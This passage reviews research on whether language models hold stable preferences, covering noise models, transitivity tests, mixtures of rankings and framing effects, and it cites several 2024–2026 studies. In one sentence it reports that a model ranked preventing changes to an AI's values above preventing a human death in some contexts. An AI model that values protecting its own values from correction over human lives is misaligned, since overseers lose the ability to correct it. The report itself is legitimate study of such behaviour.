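O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, worked out what follows if a person has one stable preference but makes random errors. Suppose someone values a gamble at exactly $10 and a researcher offers a sure $11 instead. Each time the person answers, a random error changes the $10 a little. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1 in choices and $4 in stated values, then

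share choosing the sure $11 = Φ(1/1) ≈ 84%

share valuing the gamble below $11 = Φ(1/4) ≈ 60%,

where Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below a given number. This person looks 24 points more cautious when choosing than when valuing, although the $10 never changed.

If errors from this kind of noise are as likely to be too high as too low, each answer favours the truly preferred option at least half the time. The two shares can then differ by up to 50 points but must lie on the same side of 50%. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove the same rule for two bets that a person prices separately.

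The limit is looser for groups of people, because different people can make different errors. Suppose 23% of a group prefer the likely bet and always choose it, but price it higher only half the time. The other 77% prefer the long shot and always price it higher, but choose the likely bet by mistake 36% of the time. This group would choose the likely bet 51% of the time and price it higher 12% of the time, almost exactly as the students did in 1971.

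Lichtenstein and Slovic had tested a stricter version of the noise explanation. They assumed that a share p of preferences truly favoured the likely bet in both tasks, and that within each task, everyone had the same error rate. To fit their results, p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, but it can never exceed 0.25. This rules out uniform error rates, but not the mixture in the example above.

O'Donoghue and colleagues then reanalysed 323 earlier experiments on people. In 72% of them, people favoured the safer option more when choosing than when valuing, but under their strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the experiments differed significantly from what one stable preference allows. This is weaker support for stable preferences than it seems, because the test often misses real differences. In other experiments that recorded choices and valuations from the same people, they rejected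 a stable average preference in about 80% of 84 groups of tasks. However, choosing made people more cautious in only about half of the groups and less cautious in the rest.

### What noise could explain in the model results

A single model run many times has no differences between people to average over, so the same-side rule applies to it directly, provided that it has one preference rather than a mixture of rankings. The published averages do not break this rule. If all pairs and models behaved alike, the 38.9% and 9.5% at the lowest setting would follow from choosing the likely bet 82% of the time and pricing it higher 52.5% of the time:

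0.82 × 0.475 ≈ 0.389 and 0.18 × 0.525 ≈ 0.095.

Both shares are above 50%, so one noisy preference could produce them. At the highest setting, the corresponding shares are about 93% and 73%. Noise could therefore explain why choices and prices differ, why most reversals go in the classic direction, and why the gap shrinks with more reasoning. It could also explain the low inconsistency in pairs with a clearly better bet, since errors are unlikely to change the ranking when the bets differ greatly in value.

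This calculation shows only that the averages are consistent with the noise explanation. The pairs did not all behave alike. If they had, the lower bound would have been 38.9 − 9.5 = 29.4 points instead of 34.2. Some of the difference may be luck, because with only ten runs per question, c and v would differ by roughly 16 points on average even if both true shares were 50%.

Symmetric noise cannot explain a pair whose true choice and price shares are on opposite sides of 50%, such as 80% and 35%. But ten runs are too few to establish this for one pair, because a price share of 35% would not be significantly below 50% by the test that O'Donoghue and colleagues use, although a choice share of 80% is significantly above it.

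### When errors push prices in one direction

Pricing errors may not be symmetric. A long shot with a $23.50 prize and a fair price of about $4.50 leaves much more room to overprice than to underprice. A likely bet with a $4.75 prize and the same fair price leaves much more room to underprice.

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, build a theory on a similar idea. When people find a bet hard to compare with sums of money, their price moves towards the middle of the range of possible prices. Suppose it moves a fifth of the way:

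| Bet | Expected value | Middle of the range | Resulting price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% chance of $4.75 | $4.47 | $2.38 | $4.05 |
| 19% chance of $23.50 | $4.47 | $11.75 | $5.92 |

The long shot now has the higher price, although the underlying values are equal. In the theory, the difference is even larger because a long shot is harder to compare with sure money, so its price moves further. Direct choices stay noisy but unbiased. The same stable preference can therefore lead to most choices favoring one option and most prices favoring the other, as long as the pricing errors are biased.

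Shubatt and Yang tested this on 151 people by changing the units of the answer. People who valued bets in money gave higher values to the long shots on average. Others stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each bet, and they gave higher values to the likely bets, in line with most people's choices. People were also less sure of their values for long shots than for likely bets when they answered in money, but more sure when they answered in probabilities. For delayed payments, the average reversal disappeared when people answered with a length of time instead of an amount of money.

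Scale compatibility also predicts the change for bets, because answering with a probability should draw attention to the probabilities. Loomes and Pogrebna found that all bets were overpriced. This fits scale compatibility better than a pull towards the middle, which should lower the prices of likely bets.

Noise and overpricing can also jointly cause reversals. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, found that people took longer to make choices that their prices later contradicted, which suggests those choices were difficult. They concluded that noise produces reversals and overpricing makes most of them go in one direction. The model results could have the same two causes, since the inconsistency fell as answers became more repeatable but stayed in the same direction.

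### Which experiment would decide

The most useful next experiment would combine the method of Loomes and Pogrebna with the change of units that Shubatt and Yang used. For every pair, a researcher would ask a model to choose between the bets, price each one, choose between each bet and a series of sure amounts, and state an equivalent chance of winning a fixed prize. The explanations make different predictions:

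| Explanation | Choice and price shares for one pair | Stated price compared with the sure amount chosen half the time | Ranking when the answer is a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One preference with symmetric noise | Same side of 50% | Equal, for the median price | Same as in choices |
| Scale compatibility | Can be on opposite sides | Too high, especially for long shots | Moves towards the likely bet |
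| Pull towards the middle | Can be on opposite sides | Too high for long shots, often too low for likely bets | Moves towards the likely bet |

The comparison with sure amounts matters most because it measures the error in each price without assuming that the model values bets at their expected value. The researcher could also widen the range of prices on offer, which should change the model's stated prices if the model tends to shift them towards the middle of the range.

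Each question would need far more than ten runs. By the test O'Donoghue and colleagues use, a choice share needs to be 80% to count as above 50% with ten runs, but only 59% with 100 runs. Unfamiliar bets would also help, since these experiments are famous and a model may have learned the human pattern from descriptions of them.

The forum author suggests asking for the choice and both prices in one session, varying the order of the questions. This would test whether a model contradicts itself when it can see its earlier answers. Separate sessions would still be needed, because a model might set its prices to match a choice it had just made, which would hide the distortion the experiment is meant to measure.

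## One noisy preference or several consistent ones

Noise can make one stable preference look different in choices and in prices. It could also explain why a model picks A over B in one run and B over A in the next. Alternatively, the model may have several rankings of the options, each internally consistent, and use different ones in different runs. Or it may have no ranking independent of context and form one in response to each prompt, much as Slovic argues that people construct preferences while answering.

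The accounts make different predictions. A cycle here means that most runs favour A over B, B over C, and C over A.

| Account | Same wording every time | Different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking plus noise | The higher-ranked option wins most runs, so cycles come only from luck | Choice shares can move closer to 50% or further away, but cannot cross it |
| Several rankings, with a random draw for each choice | Cycles are possible | Choice shares change only if the wording changes how often each ranking comes up |
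| No ranking apart from the context | Choices can be perfectly consistent | The favourite can reverse, and reverses again whenever the same wording returns |

### How noise turns values into choice shares

At every choice, a random utility model adds noise to each option's fixed value, and the option with the higher total wins. The two best-known versions differ in the shape of the noise. In Thurstone's, from the 1920s, the noise follows a bell curve:

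P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where μ is an option's average value and σ² the variance of its noise. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, uses the same curve as the formula for token probabilities:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

If A, B and C have Bradley-Terry values of 2, 1 and 0, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. Some researchers use "random utility" more broadly, for any model whose values vary between choices, including a mixture of rankings.

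### Fitting one ranking to 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues mainly tested whether a single set of values could summarise a model's choices. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They ran most prompts ten times and placed each outcome in both positions. They then fitted Thurstone's model, with a separate average and variance for each outcome, and checked whether it predicted the preferred option in pairs they had left out.

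The predictions became more accurate as models became more capable. In the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. Random choices would give 25%, because two of the eight possible results for three pairs are cycles. Buchanan and Foster also found few cycles in models' economic choices, with transitivity scores from 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B to 1 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's models.

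Large models' choices are therefore far from arbitrary. The same results are weaker evidence for one noisy ranking, because the outcomes range from a kayak to a devastating asteroid impact, so most trios contain an easy comparison. Cycles are most likely among options of similar value. The accuracy score also depends only on which option wins, so choice shares of 55% and 95% count the same.

Mazeika and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typos and altered punctuation, with other question phrasings and labels, and with unrelated software logs before the question. The fitted values correlated strongly across all these versions. None of the changes recast a gain as a loss, so the result applies to neutral rewording, not framing. The correlation can also be high even when many outcomes switch order. If 50 outcomes are ranked and each odd-numbered one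 swaps places with the next, all 50 change rank, but the correlation between the two rankings is still 0.998.

When two outcomes were close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging the answers across both orders improved the predictions. But averaging would help just as much with an ordinary order bias, which also matters most in close decisions.

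### A stricter test of a single ranking

Suppose a model picks A over B in 70% of runs and B over C in 60%. If one ranking with the same noise for every pair produced these shares, A should beat C at least 70% of the time, because C is worth no more than B and should be no harder to beat. This requirement is strong stochastic transitivity:

if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 50%, then P(A over C) is at least as large as the larger of the two.

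If A beats C only 55% of the time, the share is 15 points too low, even though the majority choices still rank the options A, B, C. At 40%, it would be 30 points too low, and the majority choices would also form a cycle.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) applied this test to seven open-weight models. The models had four tasks with 50 items each: picking the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The models compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, with four wordings and both answer orders.

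To measure violations, the researchers sorted the items by how often each won. For each of the 19,600 trios, taken in that order, they calculated how far the third share fell short of the requirement. They then averaged the shortfalls, counting any share that met the requirement as zero.

Sampling noise produces some shortfall even if there is only one ranking, so the average shortfall needs a baseline. Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that converts the gap between two items' overall win rates into a choice share. The only constraint was that the curve could never fall as the gap grew. They used this curve to simulate the experiment 1,000 times, with the same number of answers per pair as the real data. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones.

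Pooling different wordings could create violations, so they repeated the analysis separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess over the baseline remained in all 27 model-task combinations they list. The table shows this excess for two tasks, along with the number of rankings needed in their mixture model, which is described below.

| Model | Moral dilemmas: excess in points | Moral dilemmas: rankings | Cities: excess in points | Cities: rankings |
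|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.9 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

### What the rejection covers

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking, even a noisy one, can explain the choices. But their test assumes that every option has the same amount of noise, while the version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted lets the noise vary between options. Suppose A, B and C have average values of 2, 1 and 0, and noise variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8. A then beats B 84% of the time but beats C, the worst option, only 75% of the time. A single ranking can therefore violate strong stochastic transitivity.

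Giving each option its own variance cannot produce a true cycle, because the option with the higher average still wins most runs. Chawla and colleagues do report a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. One trio picked from 19,600 is weak evidence, though, and a count of cycles compared with a baseline would be more convincing.

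The controls are also incomplete. One condition fixed the answer order by always putting the lower-numbered item first, which leaves order bias in place. For example, item 2 came first against item 3 but second against item 1. Suppose items 2, 3 and 1 have Bradley-Terry values of 1.5, 0.75 and 0, and coming first adds 0.5. Item 2 then beats item 3 78% of the time but beats the weaker item 1 only 73% of the time. The main analysis balances the orders, which avoids this problem, but it pools the four wordings. Balancing the orders within each wording would control for both order and wording.

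The labels may be a bigger problem. As the procedure is described, each pair got two random letters and kept them in every run. If a model favours certain letters, the error doesn't average out across runs and can look like a structured violation. Until someone repeats the test with new letters in every run, the rejection is less secure than its tiny p-values suggest.

### How consistent rankings can add up to a cycle

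Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings. Suppose it ranks three options ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A two-thirds of the time, so its majority choices form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. Condorcet described the same paradox in elections in the eighteenth century.

Their mixture model allows up to five rankings, each with its own Bradley-Terry values:

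P(A over B) = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−(a_k − b_k)))].

The model uses ranking k with probability π_k. With probability α_k, it then chooses by coin toss; otherwise it chooses by that ranking's values, a_k and b_k. The "rankings" columns in the table give the effective number of rankings, which is 2 when two rankings are equally common but about 1.4 when one of the two has 90% of the weight.

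The researchers checked whether the extra rankings were just fitting noise by predicting choices on pairs they had left out. The mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. They also fitted the mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas. One ranking, with 59% of the weight, favored protecting children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favored protecting doctors and executives. In the human data, these rankings could come from different groups of respondents.

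The mixture leaves some of the violations unexplained. Gemma 4 31B had an excess of 3.3 points on the moral dilemmas, but the fit gave all the weight to one ranking, which by itself cannot violate strong stochastic transitivity. OLMo 3 7B had an excess of 7.7 points on the half-lives, and its fit also used only one ranking. Some other estimates of the number of rankings are close to the limit of five, where the method was less reliable on simulated data.

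Pairwise choices also reveal little about which rankings a model uses. A model that ranks A over B over C in half its runs and C over B over A in the other half will choose each item in a pair 50% of the time, as it would if it chose at random. Asking for a complete ranking of several items in each run would show which orders occur.

### Violations about facts

City populations and half-lives have correct answers, so violations there need not come from conflicting values. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's most common ranking put it 41st of the 50 cities, and two other rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third. Trios that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%. A preference for certain letters should affect all cities about equally, so patchy knowledge of Denver better explains the higher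 rate.

Extra rankings in the moral task may therefore not reflect competing moral views, since unstable judgements about particular people could produce the same pattern. Qwen 3.6 35B had almost no excess on cities but an excess of 8.6 points on the moral dilemmas, which fits the earlier evidence that models are steadier when a question has a clear answer.

### Tests that avoid sampling noise

Any mixture of rankings has to obey a limit. The share of rankings that put A above B and also B above C is at least P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1. All of those put A above C, so

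P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of human choices, explains that with up to five options, some mixture of consistent preferences is guaranteed to fit if every trio of options meets this limit.

Wasson and colleagues tested both accounts using token probabilities, which contain no sampling noise. Five models judged which of two moral violations was worse, for every pair among seven principles such as fairness and loyalty. Testing each model at six levels of severity and with two answer orders gave 60 sets of 21 choices. In 60% of the sets, the favoured answers formed a single ranking, which would happen only 0.24% of the time if each favoured answer were random. But only 13% of the sets followed the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, and 22% fitted any mixture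 of consistent rankings.

The figure for mixtures is low partly because the test is strict and allows no errors once a ranking is drawn. For example, if A always beats B and B always beats C, A must always beat C. Each set also had a fixed answer order, so order bias could have caused some of the failures. Swapping the order changed the ranking, or the violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

Averaging over all the sets made four of the five models look consistent, with almost the same ranking. But the choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the four, did not fit a mixture in any of its 12 separate sets. Averaging can therefore create a consistent ranking as well as a cycle.

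Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, found the opposite with gambles. When the chances were written as percentages, 91% of the sets across 20 open-weight models fitted a mixture and 78% fitted a single ranking. This is weak support for mixtures, because choice shares near 50% always meet the limit. Raising the temperature improved the fit because it moved choice shares closer to 50%.

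Their gambles ranged in small steps from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Choices form a cycle under a simple rule of taking the bigger prize when the chances are nearly equal and the better chance otherwise. This rule selects the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better chance between the two at the ends. People tend to make cycles in this direction, and so did the models, in 222 trios compared with 108 in the opposite direction. A model that followed the rule exactly would give the same answers every time without having a ranking of the gambles.

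### Circular choices and frame effects are different failures

A cycle requires at least three options, while a frame effect requires at least two descriptions. Neither implies the other, as two imaginary models show:

| Model | Gain wording | Loss wording | Cycle | Frame effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent within each frame | A over B, B over C, A over C | B over A, C over B, C over A | No | Yes |
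| Circular in both frames | A over B, B over C, C over A | A over B, B over C, C over A | Yes | No |

The disease problem has only two options, so it cannot reveal a cycle, however strongly the wording affects the answer. Chawla and colleagues did not compare gain and loss wordings, so the violations they found are not evidence of framing. Pooling data from different wordings can make a framing effect look like a cyclic preference. If three wordings produce the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the pooled choices form a cycle that no single wording produces.

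### The same choice inside a news article or a Reddit post

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested the context account more directly by varying the task a model was given when it made a choice. The model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or had no stated task. It could reason briefly before choosing. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices.

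In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy. The researchers tested every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and 37% of the 300 comparisons showed a significant difference. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate was also 37%, compared with 10% when they paraphrased the prompt and 5% when they changed the temperature. False alarms alone would produce a rate of 5%. The paraphrase figure is rough because it represents 3 results out of 30.

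The other experiment used 50 outcomes like those of Mazeika and colleagues and fitted Thurstone's model separately in each context. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. In the school essay, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts.

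Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, the ratio of one outcome's value to another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this gap is noise, as with the ranges of cooperation rates across payoff scales. Repeating the measurement five times in one context would show how much.

These contexts are not strictly frames, because a news article and a Reddit post have different readers and a model could sensibly write different things in them. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in preference from a guess about what the user expects. Facts are a fairer test, since a country's life expectancy does not depend on who is reading. On the two more objective traits, life expectancy and democracy, 31% of comparisons still differed, compared with 40% on the subjective traits.

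The shifts also went in the same direction across models. Compared with its own average across contexts, each of the five models ranked Global South countries higher in the video script and Global North countries higher when the prompt gave no task. A question without a task is therefore another context that shifts the ranking, rather than a neutral measure of what a model prefers.

### Which account fits the reversals

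If a model has one ranking with symmetric noise, wording can change how often it picks the option it prefers, but cannot make it pick the other option more than half the time. In Chandramouli and Gernand's study, GPT-4.1 went from almost always choosing the safe option to mostly gambling on the same topics, so its majority choice must have reversed on at least one topic. One noisy ranking can explain that reversal only if the two wordings described different outcomes, as the "at least 200" reading suggests.

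A mixture of rankings can reproduce this reversal, but only by assuming that loss wording makes the model more often follow a ranking that puts the gamble first. With two options, this assumption only restates how often the model chose the gamble. The idea becomes testable with more options, because if every ranking in the mixture puts A above B, changing the rankings' weights cannot reverse that preference. Until someone runs such a test with gain and loss wordings, mixtures explain disagreement between runs of the same prompt better than they explain framing effects.

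The context account predicts reversals that repeat across runs, as the framing experiments found. But it can fit almost any result unless it specifies in advance which option each context favours. Its extreme version is also wrong, because the correlation of 0.96 means that most of the ranking stays the same when the task changes. The evidence fits a compromise in which models rank outcomes that differ greatly in value much the same way everywhere, while context decides the order of outcomes that are close in value. Framing experiments mostly test close decisions, such as the disease problem, whose options have equal expected values.

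## What causes the shifts and what reduces them

When options are close in value, context may determine how a model ranks them. Researchers have proposed six main causes for why one wording favours the safe option and another the gamble, and several could operate at once.

| Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Models imitate human choices in their training text | Models shift in the same direction as people, by similar amounts |
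| Models recall famous test questions | The shift is large on published questions and small on new ones |
| Models read the wording as a hint about what the speaker wants | The shift shrinks if the model learns that nobody chose the wording |
| Words in the frame activate related words | The frame leaves traces inside the model, and removing them reduces the shift |
| Training on human feedback creates the bias | The shift appears or grows during that training |
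| Models answer without calculating | Reasoning reduces the shift, at least when one option has a higher expected value |

### Copying people and recalling experiments

Payne suggests that models pick up human decision patterns along with the language they learn from. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily models copy people. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, two invented currencies of equal value. This choice doesn't show which currency people like, since anyone would take the larger amount. The models still favoured payments in Tenits, about as strongly as when they were told that people had chosen fewer Tenits over more Tanas, which would show a preference for Tenits.

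In another experiment, the models read that people had mostly avoided or mostly accepted bets with possible losses, and were then offered the same bets. Qwen's loss-aversion ratio λ was 1.74 after the model read that people had mostly avoided the bets, and about 0.93 after it read that they had mostly accepted them. The size of the reported experiment, 43 or 10,583 participants, made no difference. GPT-4o's λ rose from 1.09 without any report to 1.79 when the model read the abstract of a scientific review that put the human value at 1.96. This increase is weaker evidence than it appears, because the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided.

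These experiments show that models copy behaviour they have just read about, but they don't show that training on such text caused the models' existing biases. The 1.09 result even counts against that idea. GPT-4o's training text almost certainly included many reports of strong loss aversion, yet the model showed very little until the prompt included one.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested the recall explanation on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model answered the disease problem and a problem with the same structure about an invented logistics failure. It chose the sure option almost every time in both frames, so the frame effect was 2 points on each problem. When the prompt named the experiment, the effect rose to 62 points on the disease problem and 79 on the invented one.

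Memory of the published percentages cannot explain a larger effect on a new scenario. The model may instead have learned what result to expect from a framing experiment and produced it when the prompt mentioned one. With only one scenario of each kind, the difference between 62 and 79 points is weak evidence, but the increase from 2 points to either figure is hard to dismiss. The 2-point effects could still correspond to a larger shift in log-odds, because the choice shares were close to 100%.

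Chandramouli and Gernand's results also suggest that recall is not the whole explanation. In half of their experiment, the loss scenarios were a storm and a wildfire, neither of which is a famous test question. Every model still had a gap of at least 23 points in that half without information cards.

### Wording as a hint

*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) examined 400 short prefixes that add social pressure or context to an instruction without changing the task. The prefixes represented 13 strategies of influence, which ranked in nearly the same order across model families and sizes. This suggests that different models respond to social cues in language in similar ways.

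Models also respond to hints about how they should behave. In Bose's experiment, when the prompt named the experiment, a sentence describing the model as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others reversed the frame effect to −32 points on the disease problem and −46 on the invented one. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models never gambled when the prompt asked for mild fear. In their illustration, the model calculates that the gamble has the higher expected value but avoids gambling because the user wants it to show fear.

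Reasoning can therefore strengthen a model's response to the prompt instead of correcting it. But asking a model to act afraid is a much more explicit cue than changing "saved" to "will die", so these experiments show that models act on hints but don't show that hints cause ordinary framing effects.

### Traces of the frame inside a model

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for word associations in the internal states of three small models. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, has 24,070 decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between personal roles. They reframed each decision to favour the option the model had originally rejected. Value-tinted narration retold the scenario to highlight a value that supports that option. Temporal framing described the short-term consequences of that option and the long-term consequences of the other. Vivid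 wording made the rejected option more concrete.

The table shows how often the decision changed, with the rate for neutral paraphrases in brackets.

| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 40% (18%) | 36% (21%) | 47% (22%) |
| Temporal | 30% (23%) | 23% (16%) | 38% (20%) |
| Vivid | 17% (19%) | 9% (11%) | 14% (14%) |

Vivid wording had no more effect than a paraphrase. The other two kinds of rewrite had more effect, but they may not have preserved the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" could become "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". The rewrites scored highly on an automated check for preserving the facts, but a reader could reasonably judge those two posts differently.

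Hwang and colleagues used a logit lens, which shows the tokens a model would favour if it had to answer partway through its calculation. Temporal framing brought up words such as "immediate" and "instantly" in Mistral. Value-tinted narration brought up only fragments of words with no clear theme, so the evidence for word associations is weakest for the framing that changed the most decisions. A prompt about "right now" would also be expected to make a model more likely to produce "immediate", so the Mistral result does not show that the association changed the decision.

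In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that frames appear as distinct hidden states. They gave two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and GLM-4 9B, multiple-choice knowledge questions, asking either which option was correct or which options were incorrect. They added a meaningless token to the end of each prompt and recorded the model's internal state at that token. In the middle layers, the states for the two phrasings were clearly separate.

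Gao and colleagues then swapped the states, running each prompt with the state recorded from the other. The overlap between the questions answered correctly under the two wordings rose by 1 to 5 points, and accuracy rose by up to 4 points. Replacing the state with random values disrupted the answers much more than swapping did, so the content of the state affects the output.

The swap is weaker evidence that the state carries the effect of the frame. If the state carried the whole effect, the two prompts would exchange answers and the overlap would stay the same. Instead, the answers to both prompts became more accurate, which suggests some other influence. The experiment also used questions with right answers, so it does not show that gain and loss wording creates two hidden preferences.

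### Human feedback or earlier training?

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on examples of good answers (instruction tuning) and then on people's ratings of its answers. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found stronger biases in instruction-tuned models. These included the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior third option makes a similar but better one more popular, and the certainty effect, a disproportionate preference for guaranteed outcomes.

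*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning by fine-tuning different pretrained models on different instruction data. Models that started from the same pretrained model generally had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same instruction data. The two findings are compatible if pretraining creates a tendency and instruction tuning makes it more visible.

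Later training can also change a model's general attitude to risk. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) gave investment questions to a base model and to versions trained to be harmless, helpful and honest. When told to be risk-loving, the base model invested an average of 6.16 in the question with the smallest amounts, while the version trained on all three goals invested 0.99. But general caution raises the share of safe choices under both wordings, so it is not a frame effect.

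The ratings used in training may depend on wording. In a survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of equivalent prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. The average ratings within a pair differed by 17.7 points, but only one of the two differences was statistically significant. Ratings would have to shift in a consistent direction to teach a model a consistent bias, and two pairs are too few to show whether they do.

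### Twenty models and 360 people

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared reasoning models with conversational ones. They gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States three pairs of gambles that resembled classic problems but used different numbers to make recall less likely.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.0 and 32.6 |
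| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 and 0.8 |

Every pair of options had a gain version and a loss version with the same amounts. The prompt either stated the probabilities or listed 20 or 100 past results for each option. The order of the options also varied, and the prompt asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical justification. Each model answered the resulting 324 questions ten times at a temperature of 1.

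Ge and colleagues compared the models' choice shares with those of people and of an imaginary agent that always maximises expected value. The models formed two clusters. The frontier reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the agent. The conversational models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, had correlations below 0.5. The reasoning models also gave nearly the same answers in both orders, while the conversational models often did not.

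Neither cluster resembled people, whose choices correlated at 0.14 with the imaginary agent's and at most 0.42 with any frontier model's. This is evidence against the imitation account, at least as an explanation of how large the models' shifts are.

The reasoning models also appeared to be insensitive to gain and loss framing. But winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, so the two versions of a pair are not frames of one decision. The study measures consistency as

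1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|,

where p is the share choosing a particular option. To be consistent, a model has to switch options when gains become losses. The table applies this to the second pair, with the gamble listed first.

| Decision rule | Choice for gains | Choice for losses | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | Gamble | Sure amount | 100% |
| Prospect theory's usual pattern | Sure amount | Gamble | 100% |
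| Toss a coin | Either | Either | 100% |
| Always take the sure amount | Sure amount | Sure amount | 0% |
| Always take the first option | Gamble | Gamble | 0% |

The measure gives the highest score to the classic human pattern of avoiding risk when choices are framed as gains and taking risks when they are framed as losses. It gives zero to someone who is cautious in both cases. This may explain why people seemed less sensitive to framing than the conversational models, a result that surprised the researchers. Order bias alone also produces a score of zero, so some of the conversational models' apparent sensitivity to gains and losses may come from the order of the options.

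### Past results and paired models

All the frontier models followed expected value less closely when given past results instead of probabilities. This description-history gap was modest for the reasoning models among them and large for the conversational ones. Most open-weight reasoning models also had a large gap, so training a model to reason does not reliably remove it.

Missing information could explain part of the gap. In the first pair, the true averages differ by only 0.36, but the averages of two lists of 20 results would typically differ by about 12 through luck alone, so even a model that calculated perfectly would often favour the option with the lower expected value. Many models came closer to expected value with lists of 100 results.

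Ge and colleagues compared conversational versions of three open-weight models (Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 30B and Olmo 3 7B) with versions trained for mathematical or extended reasoning. In all three pairs, the reasoning version fell into the cluster whose choices were close to expected value. They conclude that mathematical training is a key difference between the clusters.

Reasoning versions differ from conversational ones both in their training and in writing out their working when they answer, so the comparison cannot show which difference changes their choices. The Olmo pair suggests that the working matters. Its conversational version was trained from a checkpoint of the reasoning version, taken after the first stage of reasoning training, but it still behaved like a conversational model, so reasoning training alone was not enough to change its behavior.

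The later training stages, which train on preferences and on answers that a program can check, showed no systematic effect on the models' choices. This holds better when models are given stated probabilities than when they are given past results. With past results, the correlation between a four-parameter version of prospect theory and the choices of Olmo 3 7B Think rose from 0.61 after the first stage to 1.00 after the last, so its choices had become much more orderly.

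Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models' choices closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical one often helped less. The prompt asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so the models may have chosen first and justified the choice afterwards.

Three pairs of gambles are a narrow basis for a claim about risky choice in general. The p-values below 0.001 for the two clusters come from resampling runs of the same three pairs, so they do not show whether the result holds for other gambles. With ten runs, a choice share near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, although the researchers report that 50 runs gave similar results.

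### When expected values are equal

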